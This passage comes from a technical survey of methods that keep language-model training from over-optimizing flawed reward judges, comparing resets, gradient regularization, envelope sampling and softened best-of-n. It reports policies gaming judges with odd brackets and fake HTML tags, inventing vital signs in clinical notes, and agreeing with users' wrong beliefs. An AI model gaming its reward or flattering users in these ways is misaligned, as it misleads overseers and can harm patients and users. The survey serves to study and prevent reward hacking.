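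Resets add no work to a training step, but they require many more steps. They also carry a risk that these averages don't show. If the policy learns an exploit in one round, the exploit becomes part of the next reference and no longer adds to the penalty, so people should check the policy before each reset. With that check, resets are worth trying when a well-tuned penalty has stopped the policy from moving and people still prefer each new checkpoint to the last.

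### Gradient regularization

If resets help by leading the policy to places where the gradient is small, training can also aim for those places directly. Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the objective:

E[ r(x, y) ] − γ · ‖gradient of E[ r(x, y) ]‖².

γ sets the strength of the extra term, and there is no reference policy. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but the slopes around a sharp peak are steep, so the extra term steers training towards flat peaks.

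The argument that flat peaks have more accurate scores starts from the fact that small changes to the policy's weights barely change the reward there. Under some assumptions, small changes to the policy's responses then barely change their scores either. If the true reward also changes only gradually between similar responses, a proxy that scores two near-identical responses very differently must be wrong about at least one of them. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer top marks only when it contains a particular pattern of brackets. Removing one bracket would then lower the score sharply, although the answer would be just as wrong. A policy at a flat peak rarely produces such pairs of responses.

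The method computes the usual gradient, moves the weights a tiny step along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows which way to move the weights to make the gradient smaller. In one setup, the second calculation raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so each training step took about 1 percent longer.

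The proof assumes that responses vary continuously and that their random variation follows a normal distribution. Text meets neither condition, and there is no agreed measure of how similar two responses are. The true reward isn't smooth either, since changing one digit in a mathematical answer can make it wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a flat peak that is wrong. They didn't see this happen, but flattery seems a likely case, because a flattering answer usually keeps its high score when reworded.

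They tested the method on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the comparisons for the reward model and judged the finished policies against reference answers. They also tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the reward came from either a verifier or a 1.5-billion-parameter LLM judge that could see the correct answer. The figures are win rates for instructions and accuracy for mathematics.

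| Task and policy size | Starting model | No regularization | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with LLM judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
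| Mathematics with LLM judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |
| Mathematics with verifier, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |

Exploitation was clearest with the LLM judge. Without regularization, policies learned to confuse the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent. Both the KL penalty and gradient regularization prevented the collapse. These exploits depended on odd formatting, the kind of error that gradient regularization should catch according to the theory. The verifier still gave better results than the judge.

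The margin over the KL penalty is less certain. The researchers put the penalty in the loss, and Shah and colleagues got lower scores that way than with the penalty in the reward. On the mathematics problems they also used β = 0.05 without tuning it, although they didn't tune γ there either. For instructions, they did three repetitions of the whole process, including SFT and the reward model, with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Gradient regularization beat the penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points. With the most accurate of the three reward models, resets did best, at 42.4 percent against 40.2 for gradient regularization. The penalty's result varied from 25.1 to 38.5 percent across the repetitions, so the choice of method mattered less than the quality of the starting policy and reward model.

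However, in a side experiment on Reddit summaries with the 1-billion-parameter policy, the best setting of gradient regularization reached 58.4 percent, below the 62.2 percent for the tuned penalty in the main comparison. The two experiments may have differed in length, and the side experiment had only one run per setting.

Gradient regularization is therefore most attractive when the reward comes from a weak judge that odd formatting can fool. It may also save money. A small policy trained with regularization and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge did as well as one trained without regularization and with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and training took slightly less time. The researchers who proposed it believe it can replace the KL penalty entirely, but nobody has yet shown that it can do so for a reward model that overrates fluent flattery.

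### Choosing which responses experts label

When expert labels are scarce, it matters a great deal which responses the experts label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) considers a team that has a few expert labels to correct an LLM judge before training begins. Labelling the starting model's responses will probably miss any judge error that affects only responses the model rarely produces. The paper proposes envelope sampling, which looks for responses that a policy might produce more often after training.

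For each response, the envelope is the highest probability that any plausible trained policy would give it. A policy counts as plausible if it is the best policy for some reward within a set distance of the judge's. Dividing these values by their total gives a distribution to sample from. The authors prove that no other distribution has a better worst-case guarantee of covering what the final policy might produce, and that this distribution depends only on the policy trained against the uncorrected judge. In practice, a team would:

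1. train a temporary policy against the uncorrected judge;
2. sample from it, keeping rarer responses with a higher probability;
3. have experts label the samples, and correct the judge;
4. train the final policy from the original model.

The temporary policy finds the exploits before the final policy can learn them. In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge overrated notes with plausible but invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra, standing in for a physician, labelled just eight notes. Another model then used the labelled notes to rewrite the judge's rubric.

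| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling the starting model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented serious harm, although the final policy was barely better than the starting model.

The other experiment used trivia questions about which the user had stated a wrong belief. The model agreed with the user only 3.1 percent of the time, but the exact best policy for a judge that rewarded agreement was wrong 37.7 percent of the time. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's own answers left that error rate above 33 percent, while 256 labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1 percent. Labelling every possible answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the model.

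Labelling the starting model's responses is a weak baseline, because a second round of ordinary retraining would also label responses from a policy that had learned the exploit. According to Dandapanthula and colleagues, the extra weight on rare responses is needed when the judge overrates several kinds of bad response to different degrees. The guarantee also assumes that the judge's errors are limited in size, which developers usually can't verify. Still, the method requires only one additional training run, which is probably worthwhile where a physician's or lawyer's time is the main expense.

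### Softened best-of-n

Best-of-n picks the response with the highest score, so a single overrated response can determine the result. Softened best-of-n, which *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes, instead draws one of the n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the response's score and T is a temperature. When T is near zero, this is nearly the same as ordinary best-of-n, and when T is very high, all n responses are almost equally likely.

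Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, show that adding a certain kind of random noise to the scores and keeping the highest gives exactly the same choices. The noise also helps keep the reward model's training data private. As n grows, and without any training, the output approaches ρ · exp(r/T) / Z, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = T. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen response at T = 1 is overrated by about 1 point on average in the limit, whereas with ordinary best-of-n the overestimate keeps growing. But getting close to the limit can take around 10,000 draws when rewards span 5 points and T = 1.

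Softening doesn't always help. In the three-response example, softened best-of-n with very many draws can do no better than the best KL penalty, which falls far short of ordinary best-of-n with 36 draws. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses T by finding the point where the true reward stops rising, but it needs a sample of responses with known true rewards. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested softening on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, with 75 candidates per choice. No single temperature was best for both safety and task success under every kind of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest. Softening is worth using when a team already runs best-of-n and has some trusted scores to set T.

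### The measures compared

| Measure | Error it addresses | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on fresh comparisons | Errors that the policy has begun to exploit | Labels, a reward model and a policy run per round | Less over-optimization over four rounds (Wolf and colleagues) |
| Pessimistic ensemble | Errors that only some reward models make | Several reward models score every response | β = 0.01 was enough, against 0.2 for one reward model (Coste and colleagues) |
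| Bounded reward | Extreme scores | A few scored reference responses per prompt | Mathematical argument, with a large gain in the three-response example |
| Worst-case regret | Good responses that score too low and become rare | Almost none | Peak gold score of 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO (Wang, Liu and Blanchet) |
| Reference resets | Scores that become unreliable as the policy moves | Many more training steps | 78.1% wins against 62.2% for one policy, but no gain for another (Ackermann and colleagues) |
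| Gradient regularization | High scores that depend on small details | About 1% more time per step, plus tuning | 67.8% accuracy with a weak judge, against 55.5% for a KL penalty (Ackermann and colleagues) |
| Envelope sampling | Rare errors that ordinary samples miss | One extra training run and a few expert labels | Invented vital signs in 1.0% of notes, against 19.8% (Dandapanthula and colleagues) |
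| Softened best-of-n | Single overrated responses | Many draws per answer, and trusted scores to set T | A bounded average overestimate in theory (Jain and colleagues), but a modest benefit in robot tests |
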